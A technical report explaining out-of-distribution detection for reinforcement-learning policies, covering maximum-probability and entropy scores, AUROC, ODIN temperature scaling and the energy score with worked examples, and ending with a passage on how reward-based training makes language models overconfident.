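# Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement-learning policies by temperature scaling of action probabilities

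## Policy networks, unfamiliar states and how a detector is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing inputs unlike those a machine-learning model was trained on. Most methods come from image classification, including ODIN, which *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced. The problem also arises in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. An unfamiliar input can lead the agent to take a wrong action, whereas a classifier would only produce a wrong label.

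Suppose an agent learns to walk to a goal in a building of four connected rooms, and the goal is always somewhere in the upper-left room during training. The goal is then moved to the lower-right room. *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses this set-up in one of its experiments. The agent's training doesn't cover this situation, but its network still outputs a probability for every move because it has no option to abstain. It may put 90% of the probability on a single move, which may well lead back to the upper-left room.

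The mistake can also lead to more mistakes, because one bad action can take the agent to an even less familiar state. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* that every action an agent takes alters the state that follows. An image classifier's answer, by contrast, does not affect its next input.

### From a state to an action

A *state* is what the agent observes at one moment. In the building it is a grid that records what stands in each cell. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, it is eight numbers for the craft's position, velocity, tilt, rotation and leg contact. An *action* is one of the moves open to the agent. After each action the environment supplies a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

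G = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 and the only reward is a 1 for reaching the goal, that reward is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, when the goal is twenty steps away.

A *policy* assigns a probability to each action in each state, written π(a | s). A *policy network* is a neural network that computes those probabilities. Its last layer produces one raw number per action, the *logit* z(a), and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

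π(a | s) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), with the sum over all available actions b.

With four moves and some invented logits:

| Action | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 54.60 | 0.83 |
| Left | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 |
| Right | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 |
| Down | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, a lead of two points makes "up" more than seven times as likely as "left". Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to every logit leaves all four probabilities unchanged. The softmax therefore only compares the available actions with one another, and it has no output for an unfamiliar state. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same point about classifiers, which can be highly confident on an input that belongs to no known class simply because one logit happens to be much larger than the others.

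The experiments repeatedly use two families of training methods. One is policy-gradient training, which directly adjusts the action probabilities, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering that of actions that turned out worse. Its most common variant here, proximal policy optimization (PPO), removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in a single update (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). PPO also discards data from earlier versions of the policy.

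In value-based training, the network predicts the return that will follow each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. According to *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the deep Q-network (DQN) fits these predictions to a buffer of past experience. Its outputs become action probabilities only after a softmax is applied.

### Score and threshold

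A detector reduces a state to one number, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) writes this rule as a function that returns 1 (flag the input) when the score is at or above the threshold λ and 0 when it is below. If low scores are the suspicious ones, the inequality is reversed.

The simplest score is the *maximum probability*:

M(s) = max over a of π(a | s)

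The highest action probability is 0.83 in the four-move example. A low value suggests that the state may be unfamiliar. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this score as a baseline for classifiers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the whole approach is misconceived, but still calls the score highly competitive.

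The score's main weakness, clear from the start, is that it can be high for meaningless inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the network gave its most likely digit an average probability of 91%. But real digits tended to score higher still, so a well-chosen threshold could separate much of the noise from the digits. The score can therefore be useful for ranking inputs even though it is a poor measure of confidence.

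*Policy entropy* uses the whole distribution instead of its peak:

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s), with the sum over all actions a.

With natural logarithms, the entropy in the example is 0.60. For four actions, entropy ranges from 0, when one action has all the probability, to log 4, about 1.39, when all four are equally likely. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) proposed using entropy as a detector for agents, with high values treated as suspect. They reasoned that good behavior is mostly non-random, so successful training should push entropy down in the states the agent visits, while nothing pushes it down in other states. If every visited state ended up with lower entropy than every unvisited one, some threshold would separate them perfectly, but Sedlmeier and colleagues expected the two groups to overlap in practice.

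The maximum probability and the entropy usually agree, but they can differ. Suppose a policy has four actions. If two have probability 0.5 each and the other two have probability 0, the maximum probability is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. If one action has probability 0.5 and the other three split the rest evenly, the maximum probability is still 0.5, but the entropy is 1.24.

Designers rarely have examples of the unfamiliar states a policy will encounter, so they usually set the detection threshold from familiar ones. Most detectors in OOD-RL-Bench use a high percentile of the scores from undisturbed runs. Deng and colleagues use a quantile of the scores over the states that a trained policy visited. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar states but also interrupts the agent more often in ordinary ones. How much those interruptions matter depends on what a flag triggers, which might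 be a call to a human or a switch to a slower but safer controller.

### Error rates and AUROC

Here are ten invented policy entropies, five from states unlike training and five from states like it.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar states | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Familiar states | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

If the detector flags every state that scores 0.65 or above, it catches four of the five unfamiliar states, so its *true positive rate* is 0.8. It also flags one of the five familiar states, so its *false positive rate* is 0.2. Raising the threshold to 1.05 eliminates the false positives but lowers the true positive rate to 0.6. Each threshold gives one such pair of rates, and plotting the pairs gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

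The area under that curve, the *AUROC*, summarizes the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note. Five unfamiliar and five familiar states make 25 pairs. The unfamiliar states at 1.30, 1.20 and 1.10 score higher than all five familiar ones, the state at 0.70 scores higher than four, and the state at 0.40 scores higher than two. That makes 21 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.84, whereas guessing gives 0.5. The digit classifier that gave noise an average confidence of 91% had an AUROC of 0.90 for telling noise from digits.

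A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. Many papers therefore also report the *false positive rate at 95% true positives*, which is the fraction of familiar states the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. With only five unfamiliar states, the detector has to catch all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold must drop to 0.40. At that threshold it also flags three of the five familiar states, a false positive rate of 0.6.

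Current work also shows the gap between the two measures. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, report an average AUROC of 0.958 over six environments for a detector that uses changes in state from step to step and does not use the policy's logits. Its false positive rate at 95% true positives is 0.128, so at that setting it would falsely flag about 128 of every 1,000 ordinary time steps.

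Papers differ on which class counts as positive, and the choice affects this second measure. Sedlmeier and colleagues and OOD-RL-Bench treat the unfamiliar case as positive. Li and colleagues treat the familiar case as positive, so they set the threshold to pass 95% of familiar images and measure the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. For maximum probability, entropy and similar scores, that share averaged above 60% over 14 image classifiers. With the same ten entropies as before, a threshold that passes all five familiar states also passes two of the five unfamiliar ones, a rate of 0.4 instead of the 0.6 found under the other convention. The AUROC is 0.84 under both.

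Neither measure reflects how rare unfamiliar states are. Suppose they make up one state in a hundred, and the detector has the rates from the first threshold, 0.8 and 0.2. In a thousand states, it correctly flags 8 of the 10 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 198 of the 990 others, so fewer than one flag in twenty-five is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel raised this problem of base rates and, alongside the AUROC, reported the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flags that are correct.

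### Unfamiliar states and bad recommendations

Studies do not agree on what makes a state unfamiliar. Sedlmeier and colleagues count every state that the agent did not encounter in training as out of distribution. Deng and colleagues count a state as in distribution if the trained policy visits it with substantial frequency in its original task, and their detector can accept a state that the policy has never met exactly if it resembles states it has met. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) adds a case that neither definition covers well. The rules by which one state leads to the next may change, for example when a lander's engine becomes stronger, while each state still looks ordinary on its own. Maximum probability and policy entropy depend only on the current state, so they can detect such a change only after it has carried the agent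 into states that look different.

However unfamiliarity is defined, whether a state is unfamiliar is a separate question from whether the recommended action is bad. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent mostly cares about the action. Detectors are popular because unfamiliar states are easier to check for than bad actions, and because people expect the two to occur together, as they often do.

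A policy can also give useful advice in unfamiliar states and poor advice in familiar ones. In another of Deng and colleagues' tasks, a locked door divides the building, but the policy was trained in a building with no doors. After the agent fetches the key and opens the door, the door stays in view, so every state contains an object that was absent from training. The policy's advice is still useful there because the remaining task is to walk to the goal, which the policy can do. Conversely, a policy whose training stopped too early can recommend poor moves in rooms it has crossed many times. Deng and colleagues therefore warn that a weak policy's advice may be unreliable even inside its training distribution.

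Safety engineers make a similar distinction. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the domain the system was designed for, but a European sign that the model gets wrong because it failed to learn it, owing to how its developers tuned the training, is still inside that domain.

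Maximum probability and entropy measure how evenly the network's output is spread over its options, so they don't directly measure whether a state is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues raise this objection for classifiers and describe failures in both directions. A network trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane shares the features that distinguish cats from dogs. A network can also divide its probability among several correct labels when a photograph from the familiar data contains several objects. In their test, the AUROC for separating such photographs from images of unknown classes was only around 0.6.

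Robot policies can also make errors without being uncertain. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a policy that may confidently place an object in the wrong location. It therefore divides failures into erratic behavior and steady lack of progress, and uses a separate detector for each. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also combines two signals, one for a run of unfamiliar observations and one for uncertainty in the actions.

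An AUROC depends on whether the labels mark unfamiliar states or bad recommendations. Suppose the recommended move is bad in four of the ten states, the unfamiliar ones with entropies of 1.30 and 0.40 and the familiar ones with entropies of 0.60 and 0.50. Pairing each of these with each of the six states where the move is good gives 24 pairs, and the state with the bad move has the higher entropy in 12 of them. The AUROC for finding bad recommendations is therefore 0.50, no better than chance, although the same entropies gave 0.84 for finding unfamiliar states.

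## ODIN: temperature scaling from image classifiers to action distributions

Maximum probability reads a network's confidence straight from the softmax. ODIN reads it after dividing every logit by a positive number T, the *temperature*:

π_T(a | s) = exp(z(a)/T) / Σ exp(z(b)/T), with the sum over all available actions b.

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and flattens the distribution, while a temperature below 1 widens the gaps and sharpens it. The four-move example, with logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, gives the following distributions.

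| T | Up | Left | Right | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.979 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.831 | 0.112 | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.579 | 0.213 | 0.129 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 0.310 | 0.253 | 0.229 | 0.208 |
| 1000 | 0.2506 | 0.2501 | 0.2498 | 0.2496 |

"Up" stays on top in every row because dividing the logits by a positive number can't change their order. Researchers use temperature scaling both for calibration, where T makes a network's confidence match how often it is right, and for detection, where T helps separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. These uses need different data and often lead to very different temperatures.

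### Temperature as calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it correctly labels 80% of the images it labels with 80% confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the image classifiers of the time were mostly overconfident. They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the *expected calibration error*. It was 16.5% for a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Dividing all the logits by one well-chosen temperature reduced it to 1.3%.

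To find that temperature, Guo and colleagues used labeled examples that the network had not seen in training. They chose the T that makes the correct labels most likely, which means minimizing

L(T) = −(1/n) Σ log π_T(y_i | x_i)

where y_i is the correct label of example x_i. Suppose a two-class network always puts its preferred class 3 points ahead. Its stated confidence is then 0.953. If it is right only 80% of the time, L(T) is lowest where the tempered confidence equals 0.8, at T = 3/ln 4, or about 2.16.

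The fit is quick because T is the only number to find. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, with a single minimum as long as the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets them all right, more confidence always lowers the loss, and the best temperature is zero, which makes the network completely certain. This can easily happen by luck with a small set of examples, so they suggest keeping T at or above 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a network after training, and notes that it can't reduce accuracy because the top prediction never changes.

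However, a temperature fitted this way carries no information about unfamiliar inputs. Guo and colleagues assume that the fitting examples come from the same distribution as the training and test data. The method also needs correct answers. Reinforcement learning supplies rewards rather than correct actions, so robotics researchers who fit a temperature to a policy take the correct actions from demonstrations.

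### How ODIN works

A detector only has to score familiar inputs higher than unfamiliar ones, and the scores don't have to be meaningful as probabilities. Liang, Li and Srikant built ODIN on this looser requirement in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN works with an already trained classifier and doesn't change its weights.

It begins by running the classifier on an image x and computing the tempered probability of each of the N classes:

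S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ exp(f_j(x)/T), with the sum over all classes j.

Here f_i(x) is the logit for class i. Let ŷ be the class with the highest probability. ODIN now changes the image very slightly, in the direction that makes the network more confident in ŷ:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ log S_ŷ(x; T))

The gradient ∇ gives the rate at which log S_ŷ changes as each pixel value increases. ODIN uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability. The network then processes the altered image, and ODIN flags the image if the highest tempered probability is at or below a threshold. If the image passes, its label still comes from the unaltered version.

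This small change reverses a known way of fooling classifiers, in which an attacker alters an image to make the correct label less likely. It helps because familiar images respond to it more. For a small ε,

log S_ŷ(x̃; T) ≈ log S_ŷ(x; T) + ε · (sum of the absolute values of the gradient)

Liang and colleagues found that when a familiar and an unfamiliar image had the same score, the familiar one tended to have the larger gradient, so the perturbation raised its score more. If the perturbation size ε is too large, the approximation no longer holds and detection gets worse.

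Their explanation of the temperature relies on two quantities. One is the average lead of the top logit over the others, and the other is the average squared lead:

U1 = (1/(N−1)) Σ (f_ŷ − f_i)

U2 = (1/(N−1)) Σ (f_ŷ − f_i)²

Both sums run over every class except ŷ. When T is large, ranking images by their top probability is approximately the same as ranking them by U1 − U2/(2T). In the experiments, familiar images usually had a higher U1, which helps the detector. But among images with the same U1, the familiar ones had a higher U2, which makes detection harder.

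Liang and colleagues illustrate the second effect with a photograph of a dog. The network's output for "dog" is close to its output for "cat" and far above those for "car" and "truck", so the leads are very unequal and U2 is large. An unfamiliar image might have one high output and nine similar low ones. Since U2 is divided by T, a high temperature removes most of this penalty, and raising T above about 100 removes little more. The paper also proves that, without the change to the image, the detection error approaches a constant as T grows.

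### Results on images

Liang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, or on CIFAR-100, and tested them on images from other datasets and on random noise. They chose T from ten values between 1 and 1000 and ε from 21 values between 0 and 0.004. Like Li and colleagues, they counted familiar images as positive, so the false positive rates below are the shares of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar.

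ODIN's best-known result comes from a DenseNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Detection by maximum probability alone accepted 34.7% of cropped TinyImageNet photographs as in-distribution. ODIN reduced this to 4.3% and raised the AUROC from 0.953 to 0.991.

The tuned settings show which part of ODIN lowered the false positive rate. For cropped photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes, the tuned settings were T = 1000 and ε = 0, so temperature scaling alone lowered the rate on the same DenseNet from 39.3% to 8.7%. For random noise shown to a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the tuned temperature was T = 1, so the small change to the image alone lowered the rate for Gaussian noise from 95.4% to 0.2%.

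Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection, more than most designers can expect to have. When they tuned on one collection and tested on another, the results usually changed little. In one of the larger declines, the false positive rate on resized TinyImageNet images rose from 7.5% with settings tuned on that collection to 14.9% with settings tuned on cropped LSUN images. Using the maximum probability alone gave a rate of 40.7%.

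ODIN did much worse when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, it reduced the false positive rate only from 57.1% to 47.2%. With the sets swapped, the rate barely changed, from 81.8% to 81.4%. Liang and colleagues also trained three networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the remaining 20 as unfamiliar. The tuned temperature was T = 1 for all three, and at least 78% of the unfamiliar images were still classified as familiar. These hard cases are probably the better guide for policies, since an unfamiliar state may differ from a familiar one only in the goal's location.

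### ODIN on classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons show smaller gains. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and ran ODIN at T = 1000 against house numbers, objects from unrelated CIFAR-100 classes, and noise. Average AUROCs over the three were:

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum probability, T = 1 | 0.867 |
| Maximum probability, T fitted for calibration | 0.868 |
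| Energy score, T = 1 | 0.880 |
| ODIN, T = 1000 | 0.887 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.897 |

ODIN scored 0.02 higher than plain maximum probability on average, but it scored lower on the house numbers (0.847 against 0.859).

In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) tuned ODIN for two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They tried temperatures of 1, 10 and 100 and three sizes of image change, including none. In three of four cases, the best setting was T = 1 with no image change, which is the same as using maximum probability. In the fourth, it was T = 10, also with no image change.

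Their test was unusual because the unfamiliar photographs showed the same kinds of object as ImageNet but were collected differently. On one such set, a newer version of ImageNet, every detector performed close to chance, and ODIN's AUROC was 0.62 for one network and 0.59 for the other. On ObjectNet, where the photographs differ more from ImageNet's, ODIN's AUROC was about 0.89 for both networks.

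Neither of these small studies can settle how ODIN compares across the field, but they do show that T = 1000 is not a safe default. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) describes a method by Krumpl and colleagues that replaces the single temperature with one computed for each input from the activity of the network's middle layers.

### From classes to actions

ODIN works on a policy network with the same formulas, with states in place of images and actions in place of classes. Deng and colleagues, whose comparison appears later in this report, applied it this way.

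The small change to the input makes less sense for many states than it does for photographs. All pixel values share one scale, whereas LunarLander's state mixes positions, speeds and angles, so the same ε can be negligible for one number and large for another. The leg-contact values are either 0 or 1, and the grid cells in the four-room building hold codes for objects. Moving these by a few thousandths produces a state that could never occur. With ε = 0 the problem disappears, and ODIN reduces to maximum probability at a chosen temperature:

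M_T(s) = max over a of π_T(a | s)

This score doesn't even need the logits. Write Z for the sum of exp(z(b)) over all actions, so that π(a | s) = exp(z(a))/Z. Raising this to the power 1/T gives

π(a | s)^(1/T) = exp(z(a)/T) / Z^(1/T)

The factor Z^(1/T) is the same for every action, so it cancels when the results are rescaled to add up to 1:

π_T(a | s) = π(a | s)^(1/T) / Σ π(b | s)^(1/T)

Tempering a policy therefore means raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalizing. Mattei and Loureiro give the same identity for classifiers. At T = 2 the power is a square root, so the four-move probabilities of 0.831, 0.112, 0.041 and 0.015 become 0.912, 0.335, 0.203 and 0.123. Dividing these by their total of 1.574 gives the T = 2 row of the first table. Someone with only a policy's recorded action probabilities can compute M_T at any temperature, provided the record keeps enough digits.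 A tiny probability rounded to zero stays at zero, although at T = 1000 its true value would have counted almost as much as the largest.

### When temperature changes the ranking of states

The AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks states. If a new temperature lowers all the scores but keeps them in the same order, the AUROC does not change, and a designer only has to move the threshold. The number of actions determines whether a new temperature can change the order.

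With two actions it can't. Let d be the gap between the two logits in some state. Then

M_T(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

With two actions, the maximum probability rises with the logit gap d at any positive temperature T, so every temperature ranks states by the size of the gap. States with gaps of 1 and 3 score 0.731 and 0.953 at T = 1, and 0.525 and 0.574 at T = 10. Raising T moves the scores closer together but keeps their order, so the AUROC and the false positive rate at 95% true positives do not change. Policy entropy gives the same ranking in reverse, since it decreases as the maximum probability rises. Only a separate temperature for each state, as in the method of Krumpl and colleagues, could change the order.

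ODIN's small change to the input does not alter this conclusion. With two actions, the gradient of log S_ŷ is the gradient of d times a positive number, and taking the sign removes that number. For a fixed ε, ODIN therefore makes the same change to the state at every temperature.

With three or more actions the order can change. Consider a familiar state in which two actions are equally good, perhaps because the goal lies diagonally ahead and the agent can start with either move. Its logits are (8, 8, 0, 0). In an unfamiliar state the logits are (4, 0, 0, 0). Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by its largest term gives

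M_T(familiar) = 1 / (2 + 2·exp(−8/T))

M_T(unfamiliar) = 1 / (1 + 3·exp(−4/T))

| T | Familiar state | Unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.948 |
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.711 |
| 5.77 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.345 | 0.332 |
| 1000 | 0.2510 | 0.2508 |

At T = 1 the detector is badly wrong. The familiar state looks suspicious because its two good actions split the probability, and the unfamiliar state looks safe. At T = 10 the order is right. To find where it flips, set the two denominators equal and write u for exp(−4/T), so that exp(−8/T) is u²:

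2 + 2u² = 1 + 3u

2u² − 3u + 1 = 0

(2u − 1)(u − 1) = 0

The solution u = 1 corresponds to an infinite temperature. The other solution, u = 1/2, gives T = 4/ln 2, or about 5.8. Above this temperature, the familiar state has the higher score. In this example, the order of the two states by entropy reverses at a much lower temperature, between T = 1.6 and T = 1.7.

The example was chosen to show a high temperature helping, but a high temperature can also hurt. If the familiar state had logits (4, 0, 0, 0) and the unfamiliar one had (8, 8, 0, 0), T = 1 would rank them correctly and T = 10 would not. A high temperature helps only if familiar states tend to have the pattern of logits that it favors.

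That pattern is simple to state. For large T, exp(x/T) is close to 1 + x/T. Substituting this into the softmax gives

M_T(s) ≈ (1/N) · (1 + (z_max − z_mean)/T)

where N is the number of actions, z_max the largest logit and z_mean the average of all of them. As T grows, the ranking of states therefore tends to the ranking by z_max − z_mean. In the example these differences are 8 − 4 = 4 for the familiar state and 4 − 1 = 3 for the unfamiliar one. The quantity is U1 multiplied by (N − 1)/N, so for a fixed number of actions it ranks states exactly as U1 does.

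Adding U2 makes the approximation closer, but it can still be well off at moderate temperatures. The familiar state has U1 = 5.33 and U2 = 42.67, and the unfamiliar one has U1 = 4 and U2 = 16. Setting U1 − U2/(2T) equal for the two states puts the flip at T = 10, while the true value is 5.8.

At very low temperatures, the ranking of states tends to follow the best action's lead over the second-best, so a state whose top two actions are tied ranks at the bottom. As T rises, the ranking gradually comes to depend on the best action's lead over the average action instead.

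The high-temperature score can be misleading for policies whose set of available actions varies. As T grows, M_T approaches 1/N whatever the logits are, so the score mostly reflects the number of legal actions. A state with two legal actions scores near 0.5, and one with four scores near 0.25. Image classifiers don't have this problem because their list of classes is fixed.

Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of actions within a state but can change the ranking of states by uncertainty. These two rankings are easy to confuse. Ray writes that a fitted temperature leaves the ranking of uncertainty scores unchanged, but the reported average AUROC rises from 0.8665 to 0.8681. A small shift like this is mathematically possible with ten classes.

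### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also has a temperature but does not use probabilities:

E_T(s) = T · log Σ exp(z(a)/T), with the sum over all actions a.

High values indicate familiar inputs here. Liu and colleagues put a minus sign in front, as in physics, so for them high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. The difference in sign causes mistakes. For example, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* gives the version with the minus sign but says that unfamiliar inputs usually get lower values, when they usually get higher ones.

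For the two states above, at T = 1:

E(familiar) = log(2·exp(8) + 2) = 8.69

E(unfamiliar) = log(exp(4) + 3) = 4.05

The energy score ranks the states correctly without a high temperature. The tie costs it nothing, because a second strong action adds to the sum instead of competing for a share of it. At T = 1 the two scores are related by

log M(s) = z_max − E(s)

which gives 8 − 8.69 = −0.69 for the familiar state, the logarithm of 0.500. Liu and colleagues argue from this identity that maximum probability throws away useful information. Familiar inputs tend to have both a higher largest logit and a higher energy score, and the subtraction cancels much of the difference. They show a CIFAR-10 image and a house number that receive maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

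For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on six unfamiliar image collections, the energy score misclassified an average of 33.0% of unfamiliar images as familiar, compared with 35.7% for ODIN and 51.0% for maximum probability. The average AUROCs were much closer, at 0.919, 0.911 and 0.909 respectively. The energy score had a lower AUROC than maximum probability on two of the six collections.

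The energy score also depends on something that the probabilities leave out. Adding a constant c to every logit changes no probability at any temperature, but it does change the energy score:

T · log Σ exp((z(a) + c)/T) = c + E_T(s)

Adding 5 to the unfamiliar state's logits turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into (9, 5, 5, 5). The action probabilities don't change, so the policy behaves as before, but the energy score rises from 4.05 to 9.05. This is above the familiar state's 8.69, so the detector now ranks the two states in the wrong order. Because different logits can give the same probabilities, nobody can recover the energy score from logged probabilities. Using their logarithms as logits gives a score of log 1 = 0 in every state at T = 1.

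Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the energy score of familiar inputs because it pushes up the logit of the correct class. But the training loss does not change when all the logits for an input shift by the same amount, so it does not fix their overall level. For an unfamiliar input, that level depends on how the network generalizes. Energy may work well in practice, but the loss alone does not guarantee that it will separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

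ODIN's high temperatures do not suit this score. As T grows, E_T(s) approaches T · log N + z_mean. For a fixed number of actions, states are then ranked by their average logit, which is roughly the overall logit level that the loss does not determine. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that raising T from 1 to 1000 made familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart, and they recommend T = 1. Kazanskii and Kasianov tried T = 0.5, 1 and 5 and found 0.5 best in all four of their cases.

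### Detecting at one temperature and acting at another

A policy and its detector can use the same logits at different temperatures. The temperatures that suit ODIN would make the policy's actions nearly random. At T = 1000, the agent in the four-move example would go up 25.06% of the time and down 24.96% of the time. Instead, the agent can keep sampling at T = 1, or always take the top action, while the detector computes M_1000 separately.

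Anyone who works from logged probabilities needs to know the temperature at which the policy produced them, because temperatures multiply. Probabilities produced at T = 0.5 and then tempered at T = 10 equal those computed from the raw logits at T = 5. In the example with two tied actions, the detector ranks the states correctly at only one of the two temperatures, T = 5 and T = 10.

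## Why a policy's action probabilities are not class probabilities

ODIN's formulas work on any set of logits, but the reasons to expect them to detect out-of-distribution inputs come from classifier training. A classifier learns from images with known labels, and its loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each label is correct. Its output for one image has no effect on the next image. None of these conditions holds in reinforcement learning, and each difference changes what a detector can infer from the probabilities.

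### No label for the right action

Rewards don't identify the correct action, so they can't replace the labels used to fit a classifier's temperature. If an agent goes up, reaches its goal twenty steps later and receives a return of 0.82, that return doesn't show whether going left would have been just as good.

A designer therefore needs a substitute for the label, such as the action an expert would take. But a temperature fitted to the expert's actions reflects agreement with the expert rather than correctness. Suppose a policy chooses between two equally good moves and always gives one of them a logit 2 higher than the other, while the expert picks the lower-scored move in half of the states. The policy never makes a mistake, but the best-fitting temperature is infinite because the policy agrees with the expert only half the time.

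Another stand-in is task success. The designer runs the policy from many states, records whether it reaches the goal, and chooses T so that the maximum probability matches the success rate. But success also depends on all the later actions, and the maximum probability can't match every success rate. With four actions it is always at least 0.25, even if the policy almost always fails, and logits of (8, 8, 0, 0) keep it from exceeding 0.5 at any temperature, even if the policy always succeeds. Measuring the success rate separately for each range of scores avoids both limits but requires many more trial runs.

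### Expected return and overconfidence

Suppose action A succeeds 70% of the time and action B 60% of the time. A policy that always picks A succeeds 70% of the time. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.7, to match its chance of success, does worse:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.67

If 70% of the images that look a certain way show cats, a classifier's loss is lowest when it gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. By contrast, a policy's expected return is linear in its action probabilities, so if the state contains everything relevant to the future, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Such a policy has a maximum action probability of 1 in every state, including those where its best action often fails.

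Recent measurements of this effect come from language models trained with verifiable rewards, where an automatic checker gives the policy's answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples a group of answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. On one competition test, the model's average confidence, computed from the probabilities of the tokens it wrote, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

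The effect on calibration was mixed. Average accuracy over five mathematics tests rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, which helped lower the expected calibration error from 0.311 to 0.248. But in the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, the calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The confidence scores still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, though the AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749.

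Ma and colleagues trace the overconfidence to the training objective. They state that, without an entropy term, any optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct trajectory (one complete answer). This is true if only one answer earns the reward. But if two answers each earn a reward of 1, and the policy gives them probabilities p and q, the expected reward is p + q. Splits of 1 and 0, 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.5 and 0.5 all give the maximum of 1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that every distribution over correct answers is optimal. Their proof therefore shows only that an optimal policy can be deterministic.

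Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, start from this indifference and attribute the collapse to sampling. Suppose a policy gives correct answers X and Y probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and GRPO samples eight answers. On average X appears 4.8 times and Y 2.4 times. Every appearance of a correct answer raises its logit, so X gains more than Y:

expected change in log(π(X)/π(Y)) = η · A · G · (π(X) − π(Y))

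Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage that GRPO gives each correct answer, and G is the number of samples. The larger X's lead, the faster it grows. A correct answer with a probability of 0.01 appears in only 7.7% of groups of eight samples, so training can rarely raise its probability. Even when all correct answers start out equally likely, one gets ahead by chance, and in a small test environment GRPO then amplified that lead.

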